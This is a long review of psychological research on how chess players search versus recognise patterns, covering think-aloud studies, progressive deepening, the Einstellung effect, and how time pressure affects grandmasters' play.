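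The model was fitted to 40 people's games and predicted 41 per cent of the moves left out of the fitting. A random guess among 25 empty squares would be right 4 per cent of the time. The model also predicted, less closely, how long people took over a move and which squares they looked at. Observers who watched short sequences of moves and judged whether people or the model had played them were right 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Versions without search predicted people's moves less well. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* includes a position in which the version without search rates a losing move highest, while the full model finds a draw that depends on a forced sequence of ten moves.

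To study learning, van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play against computer opponents over five sessions and estimated each person's depth of search in every session. They defined depth as the length of the line that the fitted model rates best for both sides. Depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, for a total of one ply, to around six. The players also overlooked fewer features and moved slightly faster, so the greater depth did not come merely from taking more time.

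The players' strength rose by 90 Elo points over the five sessions. The researchers estimated that deeper search added 36 points and better attention 46, while slightly worse feature weights lowered the total by about 7. Depth and attention also improved among 1,000 users of a mobile version who had each played at least 100 games. Their feature weights improved too, probably because they had started with worse ones.

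In another experiment, van Opheusden and colleagues varied the time limit between 5 and 20 seconds per move. People searched about 0.6 ply deeper at the longest limit than at the shortest, but they did not play any better. According to the model, they also overlooked more features when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of searching deeper.

The estimated depths are probably too high, because the model's random stopping rule often makes it continue searching after its choice has settled, whereas people tend to stop when more thought is unlikely to change their minds. With a rule that stops earlier, the estimates are lower but still increase with practice. The increase also appears in the other versions of the model that the researchers tried.

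The learning experiment is the best evidence that people search deeper as they get better at a game, but it covers only the early stage of learning. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary, describes the game as relatively simple, and the experiment's "experts" had played it for about three and a half hours, while a chess master has typically practised for years. Charness's results agree with the experiment, since he found that search depth increased with skill up to expert level. De Groot's comparison began at expert level, where Charness's sample ended.

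The study also supports a role for patterns alongside search. Nineteen people who had taken part in the learning experiment rebuilt positions more accurately than nineteen who had never played. In one example, 84 per cent of the experienced players correctly reproduced a row of three, compared with 42 per cent of the others. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that practice helps people perceive the important features more accurately, so they can evaluate more positions in the same time and look further ahead. They also expect chess experts to depend more on learned knowledge of useful features, which are much less obvious in chess.

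In a review of research on human planning, Kuperwajs (2026) uses four-in-a-row and chess as examples of tasks that require thinking many steps ahead. Chess researchers can now use large records of online games, which include the time spent on each move. They use the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much a player would gain from calculating further in each position. They have found that time pressure changes both how long players think and how well they play, and that the size of the effect depends on this potential gain. But thinking time is only an indirect measure of search, because one player may examine three positions in thirty seconds while another examines thirty.

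### Why the results differ

The choice of position explains much of the disagreement. Chassy and Gobet describe strong players as relying mostly on recognition in simple positions or when time is short, and searching extensively in complex positions when they have enough time. Weaker players may not be able to search extensively, because calculating a long line is useless without a clear picture of the board at the end of it. If so, a difference in ability would show up in hard positions but not in easy ones.

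Studies that include players well below expert level have consistently found that stronger players search more. The results are less consistent among top players. Saariluoma's international master and grandmaster searched less than half as many positions as his masters, and de Groot's grandmasters also searched far fewer than his masters.

Gobet suggested that search grows and then shrinks as players improve because they learn which moves go with which patterns before they learn the reliable evaluations that let them stop sooner. This explanation is reasonable, but the pattern may not exist. The fall in Saariluoma's study depends on the two strongest players, and the fall in de Groot's depends on comparing five grandmasters with two masters. If Gobet is right, the fall should disappear in positions that even grandmasters cannot evaluate at sight, and Campitelli and Gobet's results for strong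 masters in complex positions suggest that it does.

Transcripts leave out unspoken moves, but they can also exaggerate search. A master may recite a familiar sequence of six moves from memory, and the researcher will count six plies of search though the master hardly searched. Gobet and Simon note that strong players remember games in longer runs of moves than weaker players do. If skill changes how much of their thinking players put into words, then differences between transcripts do not exactly measure differences in search.

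Those longer runs of moves also weaken Holding's claim that differences in depth refute the recognition theory. A player who has learned several moves as a unit can look several plies ahead with one act of recall, so depth alone cannot distinguish between the theories. The number of base moves is more informative, and the result on that measure for position A favors the recognition theory.

### What remains of Simon's small tree

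Newell and Simon had estimated that human players search no more than about a hundred positions per move, counting the positions they mention aloud. The averages for position A and for Saariluoma's tactical positions are well below a hundred, so the estimate has held up well as a description of what masters do in many positions. Masters can search more than that, however. One of Gobet's masters visited 177 positions on a fairly easy problem, and Campitelli and Gobet's strong masters went far beyond the earlier averages on hard ones.

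Even a search of 600 positions would be highly selective, since a full six-ply tree has about three million lines for every position searched. Newell and Simon's inference that a program searching tens of thousands of positions is not thinking like a person also still holds. But the similarity in size between MATER's searches and those of human players now matters even less, because players search anywhere from four positions to probably several hundred, depending on the player and the problem.

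## How players cut the tree while they think

Counting positions shows how much of the tree players leave out, but not how they decide what to leave out. White has 56 legal moves in de Groot's position A, and Gobet's masters considered about three of them. To learn how players narrow the choice, a researcher has to follow their thinking move by move. Newell and Simon did this in 1964, when they tape-recorded a man choosing a move in position A. He had been active in a college chess club and they placed him below class A, so his transcript shows how one ordinary club player cuts the tree.

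He talked for almost 17 minutes. Newell and Simon divided the transcript into 25 episodes and found 64 positions in it, about as many as Gobet's masters visited. He began a line of moves 23 times, but with only eight different first moves.

### One capture, examined again and again

In position A, White has bishops on a2 and g5 and knights on c3 and e5. Black has knights on d5 and f6, bishops on c6 and e7, and a queen on b6. In the second episode, the club player noticed that the bishop on a2 could take the knight on d5, which is the winning move. He expected Black to retake with the bishop, because retaking with the pawn would leave that pawn isolated. White's knight would then take the bishop and Black's pawn would take the knight, which would isolate the pawn anyway. Next he imagined White's queen on f3, attacking both the pawn and the knight on f6. He decided Black could defend both only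 by retreating the queen to d8, and stopped there.

He came back to the capture many times. These are five of his lines, with White's move first in each pair:

| Episode | Line | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bxd5 Bxd5, Nxd5 exd5, Qf3 Qd8 | Black can defend both pieces |
| 4 | The same, then Rxc8 Qxc8 | White wins a pawn |
| 5 | The same as far as Qf3, then Qxd4, Bxf6 Bxf6, Qxf6 | White wins a piece for a pawn |
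| 14 | Bxd5 Bxd5, Nxd5 Nxd5 | White gains nothing |
| 23 | Bxd5 Nxd5, Nxd5 and the queen moves, Nxe7+ | Black loses a piece |

His evaluation dropped in episode 14 because he had just noticed that Black's other knight could recapture on d5. He had ignored this reply until then because he thought the knight was pinned.

He gave up on the capture and looked for an attack on the king. He pictured a mate with his bishop on h6 and his queen on g7, and worked backwards from it. Black's bishop on e7 was in the way, so he considered moving a knight to e4 to get rid of it. Then he saw that Black's queen could take the pawn on b2 and attack his bishop on a2. The bishop would have to move, and the only sensible square was d5, he concluded, "so let's take the Knight right away".

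This time he went through Black's three ways of recapturing. In episode 23 he decided that recapturing with the knight loses Black a piece, because White's knight attacks the queen and then forks king and rook. He overlooked that Black can take that knight, though Black still loses a piece because White's other bishop then takes the undefended bishop on e7. Recapturing with the bishop also fails, because White can exchange on f6 and fork three pieces with a knight on d7, but he never saw this. He played the same move as four of de Groot's five grandmasters, although some of his reasons were wrong.

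### Progressive deepening

Most chess programs of the time used depth-first search, which follows a line to its end, steps back one move, and tries the next alternative there, finishing each branch before starting another. A breadth-first search looks at all the first moves it is considering, then at the replies to each, and so on down the tree.

At the end of a line, the club player nearly always went back to the position on the board, whereas a depth-first search would step back one move. He also followed one line nine plies deep before he looked at six of his eight first moves, which rules out breadth-first search.

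His habit of going back to the board was de Groot's progressive deepening, which Newell and Simon described as a procedure:

1. Starting from the board, choose a new first move or return to an old one.
2. Follow it one move at a time until reaching a position that can be judged.
3. Update a short verdict on that first move and go back to the board.

A slightly modified version, in which the player may glance at several moves in an imagined position but follows only one, fits the transcript better. It accounts for 11 of the 15 places where the club player considered more than one move.

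Progressive deepening takes very little memory. Nine plies into a depth-first search, a player must remember the whole line and which alternatives remain at each step. A breadth-first search with three moves at every position would have 81 positions to store after four plies. A player using progressive deepening needs only the current imagined position and a verdict on each first move. Most of the pieces in the imagined position are still where they stand on the real board, so the player only has to remember what has changed. A player who loses track has wasted only one line and can start again.

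The drawback of searching this way is repetition. The club player had to produce a move in 74 imagined positions, and in 21 of them he repeated one he had made before. But the repetition also gave him a chance to correct himself. He noticed the knight's recapture only after going through the exchange on d5 several times.

### Where the club player cut

He cut most heavily at the first move. In the 85 seconds he spent looking for alternatives to the capture, he dismissed five ideas, three of them without considering any reply. One was a knight sacrifice on f7, which he dropped because it made no threat. Shannon had warned against this kind of screening, but it did no harm here.

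After the first move he hardly branched. In the 53 positions where he produced new moves, he usually thought of only one, averaging 1.2. Newell and Simon explained this with a list of standard responses to familiar situations. After a capture, for example, the player looks for a recapture, and when a less valuable piece attacks one of his own, he moves it away. In their words, "Behavior directly follows recognition". This is close to what Chase and Simon proposed nine years later, except that these responses are common chess knowledge rather than stored groups of pieces. The list accounts reasonably well for 39 of the 53 positions. However, Newell and Simon drew it up from the same transcript, so the fit describes the player's moves but doesn't test the explanation.

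He ended a line as soon as one side had a clear gain or loss, and judged the final position by a single feature, such as an isolated pawn or a won piece. Shannon's formula weighs several advantages against each other, but he never did. Stopping early saves a lot of work but can make a player miss a good move. *Depth of satisficing* (2015) points out that a sacrifice may look poor until the search is deep enough to show that it is the best move. It also argues that how deep people search depends mainly on the position and not on the person, because they continue until they are satisfied.

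When a line turned out well for White, he usually examined the same first move again, and when it turned out badly he switched to another. Sixteen of the 21 relevant episodes follow this rule, and only two clearly break it. He also tested plans quickly by letting Black play helpful moves or no moves at all. A plan that fails even with generous enough help can be dropped safely, but one that succeeds still has to be tested against good replies, and he did not always do this. In episode 24 he pushed his pawns at Black's king, skipped most of Black's moves and concluded that he had an easy win.

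Most of the legal moves never appear in the transcript. The player may have rejected some silently, but others probably never came to mind. A think-aloud protocol doesn't show which moves were rejected and which were never considered, and this is a serious limitation for anyone studying pruning.

Game records give a hint about which moves come to mind. *The geometry of expertise* (2014) compared online players rated above 1900 with players rated between 1000 and 1400. The weaker players more often moved a piece that stood within about three and a half squares of the opponent's last move, and more often moved the same piece twice in a row. Perhaps they look mainly at the part of the board where something has just happened. But they also exchanged pieces faster, and recaptures may account for some of the nearby moves.

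### Do masters look harder for refutations?

The club player's worst mistakes came from missing Black's best replies. Cowley and Byrne (2004), in *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing*, asked whether masters are better at finding such replies. They treated a planned move as a hypothesis and a strong reply as evidence against it. In other kinds of reasoning, people tend to look for evidence that supports their ideas.

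Cowley and Byrne compared five masters, one of them a grandmaster, with five players from a group rated about 1500 on average. Each player thought aloud for three minutes about each of three balanced middle-game positions, then said whether each line had turned out well, badly or evenly. The chess program Fritz 8 also judged the final position of each line. Cowley and Byrne counted a refutation when both the player and the program judged the line bad for the player.

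| Average per player, over three positions | Masters | Weaker players |
|---|---|---|
| Lines judged as the program judged them | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Of these, correct refutations | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Lines judged too favorably | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Lines judged too harshly | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Masters found nearly three times as many refutations. Cowley and Byrne report a probability of 0.039 that a gap this large would arise by chance, but they counted only gaps in the direction they predicted. Counting both directions doubles the probability to about 0.08. They could score only half of the lines, because the players left moves out of the others or said them unclearly.

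The difference, even if real, could come entirely from masters' greater accuracy rather than from a harder search for refutations. Masters judged 56 per cent of their scored lines correctly and the weaker players 28 per cent, and refutations made up about half of the correct judgements in both groups. Better evidence would be the number of strong replies each player tried to find, including failed attempts.

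Accuracy still matters for pruning. A player who finds a refutation can safely drop the move only if the refutation works. A player who misses a refutation keeps analyzing a bad move and may end up playing it.

### When a known solution hides a shorter one

A good move can also stop a player from properly considering other moves. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water in jugs. After solving five puzzles the same way, most people missed a simpler method on later ones. When only the simpler method worked, 64 per cent failed, compared with 5 per cent of people who had not done the first five.

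Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, tested whether chess knowledge has the same effect. They asked 34 players, from candidate masters (rated 2000 to 2200) to grandmasters, to find the shortest win in a position with two forced mates. One was a smothered mate in five moves, a famous pattern in which White sacrifices the queen so that Black's own rook blocks the king's escape. The other was a less familiar mate in three. Both begin with the same queen check, but the longer mate continues with knight checks and the shorter one with a quiet queen move to h6.

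Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter one. All six grandmasters found the shorter mate, which took three moves, but only three of the six international masters, two of the eleven masters and none of the eleven candidate masters did. The players who missed it then looked at the same position with one black bishop moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. All of them now found the mate in three. They had been able to find it the first time, but seeing the smothered mate had kept them from doing so.

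To measure the effect, Bilalić and colleagues gave the altered position to 24 weaker players who had not seen the original. They then repeated the experiment with four tactical positions and 36 new strong players, and asked them for the best move instead of the shortest win. The table compares strong players whose positions contained the familiar solution with weaker players whose positions did not.

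| Strong players, familiar solution present | Mate in three found | Best move found, four positions | Weaker players, familiar solution removed | Mate in three found | Best move found, four positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International masters (with grandmasters in the four positions) | 50% | 92% | Class A | 63% | 91% |
| Masters | 18% | 69% | Class B | 13% | 66% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 35% | Class C | 0% | 47% |

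The groups in each row performed similarly although their average ratings differed by about 550 to 630 points. Bilalić and colleagues put the effect at three standard deviations of the rating scale, or 600 Elo points. A player rated 600 points below an opponent should score about 3 per cent. The 600-point estimate is rough, because the groups were small and two groups that both score zero could still differ in ability. But the estimate from the four tactical positions is nearly the same as the one from the mate.

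The size of the effect surprised other strong players. Bilalić and colleagues showed both mates to twelve such players, who predicted on average that 74 per cent of masters and 59 per cent of candidate masters would find the shorter mate.

The players who missed the shorter mate spent eight or nine seconds looking for it, about as long as those who found it. To see what players did in that time, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tracked the eyes of a new group of candidate masters in *Why good thoughts block better ones*. These players said they were looking for another solution, but their eyes kept returning to squares that mattered only for the smothered mate, and they spent little time on the squares they needed for the shorter one.

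The effect persisted after the smothered mate was removed. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) report that players who had first seen the position with two mates took 78 seconds to solve the altered version, while similar players who had not seen the earlier position took 37 seconds.

Sheridan and Reingold found the same pattern with 17 experts and 17 unrated club players in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (2013). In one position, a familiar bishop check was good but not best, and eight players in each group chose it. They kept looking at that corner of the board to the end, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere. In three other positions, the familiar move was a blunder. No expert chose it, and both groups looked away from it over time.

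Eye movements also need to be interpreted with caution, because Sheridan and Reingold note that some players who had found the best move looked back at the same corner to plan what to do there next. Still, the contrast between the good move and the blunders suggests that familiarity alone does not stop an expert from considering other moves. Players have little reason to look elsewhere if the familiar move works, but they are free to do so once they find a refutation.

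### Discarding moves before examining them

Most players in these experiments never considered the better move, although they were trying to find alternatives. This is a drawback of the selectivity that chunking theory describes, because the patterns that bring a few good moves to mind also keep others out. The theory can explain why grandmasters are less affected, since they know more patterns and the unusual solution is more likely to be among them.

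A fixed rule can cause the same oversight. The Simons' mating procedure, restricted to checks, would find the smothered mate but miss the mate in three, because the queen's move to h6 is not a check. Such a rule can also find moves that strong players overlook. In one of the four tactical positions, White can win material with a familiar knight check or sacrifice the queen and mate in three. Seven of the twelve candidate masters missed the sacrifice. White gives check on every move of the main line, so a player who patiently tried every check would have found the sacrifice.

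Pruning by familiarity also tends to fail when the mistake does little harm. The candidate masters who missed the mate in three had still found a forced mate, and no expert in Sheridan and Reingold's study played the familiar move when it was a blunder. So the 600-point figure measures how much harder the best move was to find in positions designed to hide it. It does not mean that the players' results would have fallen to those of players rated 600 points lower.

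Players can also reject a good move because it failed in a similar position. In another experiment, Bilalić and colleagues gave three positions to twelve specialists in a particular opening. Advancing Black's g-pawn was right in the first position. In the second, White's bishop stood on a different square and the advance was wrong. The third kept the bishop there but moved a knight, which made the advance right again. All twelve solved the first two positions, but only four of the five grandmasters, and none of the seven weaker players, solved the third. Most of the players mentioned the advance but rejected it as bad. The grandmasters who succeeded were dissatisfied with their other plans as well, so they reexamined the advance.

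A player can limit this risk by putting a doubtful move aside instead of discarding it for good. Similarly, many chess programs search less promising moves to a reduced depth, then search again at full depth if the result is unexpectedly good, as Chessprogramming wiki's *Late Move Reductions* describes. Progressive deepening also lets people return to a move, but only if they have already thought of it. The candidate masters could have gone back to the smothered mate as often as they liked without ever considering the queen's move to h6.

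## How well masters play when there is little time to search

Searching by imagining one position after another takes time, but a master can recognize a familiar pattern within seconds. Psychologists have therefore tried to measure how much chess skill depends on search by studying games with short time limits. Less time should weaken a master's play only slightly if the skill is mainly recognition, but much more if it is mainly search.

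Most of the data come from ordinary competition. In classical tournaments, players have about three minutes per move on average. In rapid games, each player usually has 10 to 60 minutes for the whole game, and in blitz games 3 to 10 minutes.

### Slow games and blitz games by the same players

In 1988 Calderwood, Klein and Crandall had three masters and three class B players play some games at blitz speed and others at 90 minutes for 40 moves. Two grandmasters judged the moves. According to Vidulich and Tsang's *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (2026), the class B players did worse at blitz, while the masters seemed to play as well as they did in the slower games. Calderwood and colleagues concluded that deliberate calculation must play a minor part in masters' chess.

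The grandmasters' judgements were too imprecise to support this conclusion. In the slow games, their judgements did not distinguish the masters from the class B players, although the rating gap implies that the masters would win nearly every game between them. Judgements that miss such a large difference could easily miss a large drop in the masters' own play.

Vidulich and Tsang made the same comparison with stronger players and used a chess program to evaluate the moves. Twenty grandmasters, with an average rating of 2671, had played both a classical and a blitz tournament in the Dutch town of Wijk aan Zee in 1998 or 1999. This gave 104 pairs of games, each pair between the same two opponents. For every move after the opening, the program, Fritz, calculated how many pawns' worth of advantage the player had lost by not choosing the move it rated highest.

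| | Classical | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per move | 3 minutes | 7.5 seconds |
| Moves that Fritz could improve on | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of these errors, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Average loss over all moves, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Eighteen of the twenty grandmasters lost more per move at blitz than in slow games. The average loss nearly doubled, which Vidulich and Tsang take as evidence against the view that intuition is the main basis of expertise. But a supporter of that view could point out that, with one twenty-fourth of the time, the grandmasters still chose a move that Fritz could not improve on in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 80 per cent in the slow games. Neither theory predicted how large the loss would be, so both sides can cite the result as support.

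### Kasparov against whole teams

*The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), by Gobet and Simon, measured in rating points how much playing strength a master loses with less time to think. They used matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played four to eight strong opponents at once, many of them grandmasters. If the games ran at the usual three minutes a move, Kasparov would have had about 30 seconds for each move against six opponents, while each opponent had the full three minutes.

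To turn a result into a rating, Gobet and Simon took the average rating of the opponents and added 400 times Kasparov's wins minus losses, divided by the number of games. Suppose he scores 4.5 points from six games against opponents who average 2450. The opponents have 1.5 points, so he has won three more games than he has lost, however many were drawn. His performance is 2450 + 400 × 3/6, or 2650. (The Elo formula gives nearly the same answer, 2641, for a score of 75 per cent.)

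Kasparov's performance rating in these matches was 2646, about 100 points below his tournament rating of 2750. Gobet and Simon called the difference slight and concluded that high-level skill depends much more on recognition than on looking ahead.

The philosopher Barbara Montero, one of the critics Vidulich and Tsang cite, considered the 100-point drop in rating substantial. Frenk van Harreveld and colleagues, whom Vidulich and Tsang also cite, calculated that it would have moved the best player in the world to about 60th place. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2646 should score only 35 per cent against one rated 2750.

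The gap between de Groot's grandmasters and his experts was perhaps 450 to 650 rating points, so Kasparov at 30 seconds a move would still have kept most of his advantage over an expert who had three minutes. A drop of 100 points is large in a world title match but small compared with that gap. Gobet and Simon were trying to explain what separates grandmasters from experts, so their view that the drop is small is the more relevant one. It does not follow that recognition accounts for all of the advantage Kasparov kept.

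Lassiter (2000), in *The Relative Contributions of Recognition and Search-Evaluation Processes to High-Level Chess Performance*, disputed Gobet and Simon's conclusion. Their reply included four more matches. Gobet later gave the median performance for the enlarged set as 2682, with the middle half of the results spanning 203.5 points.

Short matches would produce much of that spread by chance. One extra half-point in a six-game match raises the performance rating by 67 points. If Kasparov won 60 per cent of his games, drew 30 per cent and lost 10 per cent, luck alone would give an interquartile range of about 150 points over six games. So the variation does not show that the shortage of time affected him very differently from match to match. For the same reason, the difference between a loss of 68 points and one of 104 deserves little weight.

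Preparation is harder to allow for. A player who knows his opponents beforehand can study their games and choose openings to suit them. He can then play the prepared moves almost instantly because he did the searching at home. This would make him look less dependent on search than he is.

### Blunders in rapid and blindfold games

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) counted blunders in games from six years of a tournament in Monaco. Leading grandmasters played each opponent there twice, once in a rapid game and once in a blindfold game, in which they saw only an empty board on a computer screen. Chabris and Hearst compared both with classical games between the same players. They defined a blunder as a move that a strong chess program rated at least 1.5 pawns worse than its own choice.

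*Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game* (Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic, 2010) repeated the rapid and blindfold counts with a stronger program and six more years of games from the tournament. The table gives blunders per 1,000 moves.

| Analysis | Classical | Rapid | Blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chabris and Hearst, 1993–1998 | 5.02 | 6.85 | 7.63 |
| Jeremic and colleagues, 1993–1998 | – | 7.21 | 9.02 |
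| Jeremic and colleagues, 2002–2007 | – | 5.84 | 8.42 |

In *Selected Publications*, Chabris summarises the first row as showing that rapid chess led to "substantially more and larger blunders" than classical chess. In an unpublished reply, Gobet took the same figures as support for pattern recognition. He pointed out that blunders had increased by 36.5 per cent, but the players had less than a sixth of the time. As a share of all moves, blunders rose by only 0.183 percentage points. The average blunder also grew by about half a pawn.

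The Monaco rapid games lasted 49 moves on average. At that length, the higher blunder rate means each player makes one extra blunder about every eleven games, so one player or the other makes an extra blunder every five or six games. Grandmasters generally consider a 1.5-pawn advantage enough to win, so the increase would change the course of a fair number of games, though a spectator watching a single game would probably not notice it.

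Gobet also argued that if search were the key to skill, and players looked at positions in proportion to their thinking time, cutting that time to a sixth should have produced a much larger increase in blunders. This does not follow, because even with ideal alpha-beta pruning, a full-width program that gets a sixth of the time loses only about one ply. A player who depended entirely on search might therefore also lose only a little strength.

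He argued more convincingly that nobody could call the increase large or small without a numerical prediction, or at least the blunder rate of weaker players for comparison. Suppose players rated 2400 made 12 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games. The grandmasters' blunder rate in rapid games would then still be much closer to their own classical rate than to the weaker players' rate. If the weaker players made seven, the shortage of time would have removed nearly all of the grandmasters' advantage, at least on this measure.

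Counting only blunders, with a threshold of 1.5 pawns, also leaves out small errors. As Gobet noted, strong players often lose through an accumulation of these. Vidulich and Tsang's measure adds up errors of every size and shows a larger proportional loss, although their players also had much less time.

More surprisingly, Chabris and Hearst found no reliable difference between blindfold and rapid play, even though blindfold players had to remember where every piece stood. They suggested that theories of expertise had neglected visualization, which connects recognising a pattern to working out how to respond. Gobet replied that imagined positions were central to Chase and Simon's theory, and that template theory explains how masters keep track of a board they cannot see.

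With the stronger program, the difference in blunders per move between blindfold and rapid games became statistically significant even in the original years, though the difference per game did not. In the later tournaments both differences were clear, and players blundered 44 per cent more often per move in blindfold games than in rapid ones. Not seeing the board therefore harms grandmasters' play. The blunder rate may understate the harm, because players may have played more cautiously when they could not see the pieces, a possibility Chabris and Hearst raised.

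Most of the change between the two periods came from the rapid games, where blunders fell by about a fifth. Jeremic, a grandmaster, thinks this was mainly because the World Chess Federation shortened the time limits in most tournaments from 2000, so players had to get used to deciding faster. Players in the later tournaments were also stronger, with an average rating of 2730 in 2007 compared with 2634 in 1993, although part of that rise reflects a general increase in ratings. If practice at faster games did help, how much a time limit harms play depends partly on what players are used to.

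### Who wins when everyone is short of time

In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), Bruce Burns examined whether the players who do best at blitz also have the highest ratings in ordinary chess. The blitz players had five minutes each, less than 5 per cent of their normal time. In three samples of tournaments, blitz results accounted for between 64 and 81 per cent of the variance in rating, a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9. Burns accepted that search matters, but concluded that differences in fast processes such as recognition explain most of the differences in skill.

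A high correlation between blitz results and ratings means that players rank in nearly the same order at blitz, but they could all be playing much worse. If every player became 300 points weaker at blitz, the correlation would be perfect. The correlation also doesn't show which process players use to choose moves quickly. Years of practice probably improve both recognition and search, so players who are good at one tend to be good at the other. Blitz results could then predict ratings well even if the ratings depended mostly on search.

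Burns also predicted that a lack of time would bring players' results closer together, because better searchers would lose their advantage. He expected this effect to be weaker among stronger players, and his data supported both predictions. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas confirmed the first in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007). On an online chess server and in world championship matches, differences in skill predicted the winner less well as time limits became tighter. But unlike Burns, they concluded that slow processes are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

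Some of the levelling may have little to do with search. In very fast games, players also lose winning positions by running out of time or moving a piece to the wrong square. Such accidents make results less predictable, whatever the players' skill consists of.

### Time trouble and second thoughts

Players in classical games often use most of their time early and then have to hurry. Vidulich and Tsang studied this in eleven world championship matches between seven champions, from Mikhail Botvinnik to Kasparov. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. On average the champions spent over six minutes a move on moves 11 to 20, but less than two on moves 36 to 40. Their average loss per move rose steadily from move 21 to move 40. They then received more time, and over the next five moves they slowed down and the loss fell sharply.

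Positions change gradually over a game, so a sudden improvement just after move 40 is good evidence that the shortage of time was causing errors. Comparing moves before and after that point may exaggerate the effect somewhat, because a player who blundered badly at move 38 might resign before move 41, leaving only the calmer games in the later group.

In the same matches, moves that took less than a minute were usually better than slower ones, except just before move 40. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, found a similar pattern in more than 215,000 moves by professional players. They compared moves by the same player in the same game, adjusting for how much search a chess program needed in each position and how much better the best move was than the second best. In classical games, each extra minute spent on a move was associated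 with a 1.8-percentage-point lower chance of playing the best move. Yet players with more time left on the clock were more likely to play the best move, by about 2.4 percentage points for each extra half hour.

Thinking does not make moves worse. Sunde and colleagues' explanation is that players think longest about the positions they find hardest, and that even a detailed measure of difficulty misses some of what human players find hard. Comparing quick and slow moves therefore cannot show how much a player gains by thinking.

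Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the position the same. In 2012 Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes to find the best move in tactical positions while thinking aloud, and compared the first move each player mentioned with the one finally chosen. Vidulich and Tsang report that the final moves were significantly better for both the stronger players (average rating 2194) and the weaker ones (1836), especially in the harder positions. Players stuck with their first idea as follows:

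| Final choice was the first move mentioned | Stronger players | Weaker players |
|---|---|---|
| Easy positions | 73% | 50% |
| Difficult positions | 22% | 25% |

On difficult positions, players close to master strength abandoned the first move they mentioned more than three times in four, and their play improved as a result. This is hard to reconcile with Capablanca's supposed remark that he saw only one move, the right one. The positions were tactical, so they rewarded calculation more than an average game position would. But players may have thought silently before mentioning a first move, in which case the comparison understates how much thinking helped.

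Online games let researchers study thousands of players in the same position. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, chose two middle-game positions that had come up often on Lichess, with over 12,000 recorded moves in each. The time limits ranged from one minute for the whole game to fifteen minutes plus ten seconds per move. In one position, a program searching one ply ahead picks the best move. In the other, it picks a worse move until it searches deeper, and the better move raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

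Players with longer time limits thought longer in both positions, but their choices were better only in the second, where searching could reveal a stronger move. Even there, the improvement soon levelled off. Weaker players gained the most from extra time, because stronger players already chose quite good moves at the shortest limits.

This result is what a recognition theory would predict, and it comes from many more players than Calderwood and colleagues had. But stronger players had less room to improve, and two positions are limited evidence for a general claim. On a harder position, where even strong players went wrong in one-minute games, they might have gained as much from extra time as anyone. The researchers also did not assign the time limits, and people who like one-minute games may be unusually good at them.

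Another large analysis found a similar levelling off. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* reports that time pressure had essentially no effect on error rates unless players had less than ten seconds for a move, and that the difficulty of the position mattered far more than either time or skill. If most of the benefit of thinking comes in the first ten seconds or so, players will lose little by having 30 seconds instead of three minutes, even if they search heavily in those first seconds.

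### How much search fits into a few seconds

All these comparisons assume that a player in a hurry has to stop searching. Few of Gobet's think-aloud players searched more than eight positions a minute. At that rate, Kasparov could have looked at only four positions in his 30 seconds, and a blitz player at only one in 7.5 seconds. But later studies recorded much faster search, and players who do not have to think aloud are probably faster still.

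Players also spend their time unevenly. Someone with five minutes for 40 moves who plays 30 of them in three seconds each has 21 seconds for each of the other ten. Yu-Hsuan Chang and David Lane found this kind of allocation in *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016). Vidulich and Tsang report that blitz players in the study took considerable time over selected moves, and that players rated around 2350 did so more than players rated around 1650. The stronger players blundered less often, and their blunders tended to be ones that only a deeper calculation would have prevented, so they were apparently calculating the shorter lines correctly even at blitz speed.

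In *Chess and the conscious mind*, Montero (2019) argues against Hubert Dreyfus's account of expertise. Based partly on two small studies of her own, she argues that players deliberate consciously even when they have one minute for the entire game.

Masters may be stronger partly because they search faster. Suppose a master can check a six-ply line in five seconds and an expert needs thirty. Blitz will then weaken the master's play much less than the expert's. The recognition theory predicts the same result, but here the master's advantage comes from faster search. Faster search could also explain Burns's correlation and the small gains of strong players on Lichess.

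A large loss in playing strength would be just as ambiguous, because a player who has time to imagine fewer positions also has fewer chances to recognise patterns in them. Gobet therefore says that his theory predicts worse play in faster games. Since less time reduces both search and pattern recognition, researchers cannot tell how much of the loss comes from each without a model that predicts their contributions.

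Players also adapt to the clock, which makes it hard to measure how much time pressure weakens their play. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) notes that players who are short of time tend to choose safer, less complex continuations. Their decisions are then easier, so their error rate rises less than it would if they faced the same positions as in a slow game.

The strongest players may adapt the most to time pressure. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), a neural network given the clock times predicted people's moves 0.73 percentage points more accurately than one without them. In severe time trouble the advantage was 2.45 points, and it was largest for the strongest players. Time pressure therefore changes some of the moves they choose, as well as how fast they play. The paper's suggested explanation is that strong players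 manage their time deliberately and have practised playing with little time left.

A drop in move quality that is small compared with the whole range of chess skill can still decide a game between equals. In the classical games at Wijk aan Zee, the winners gave away an average of 0.15 pawns per move and the losers 0.39, a difference of 0.24. The grandmasters gave away 0.18 pawns per move more in blitz than in classical chess, which is three quarters of that difference. A grandmaster who gave up searching to save time might still beat nearly every club player, but would have little chance in a tournament against other grandmasters.

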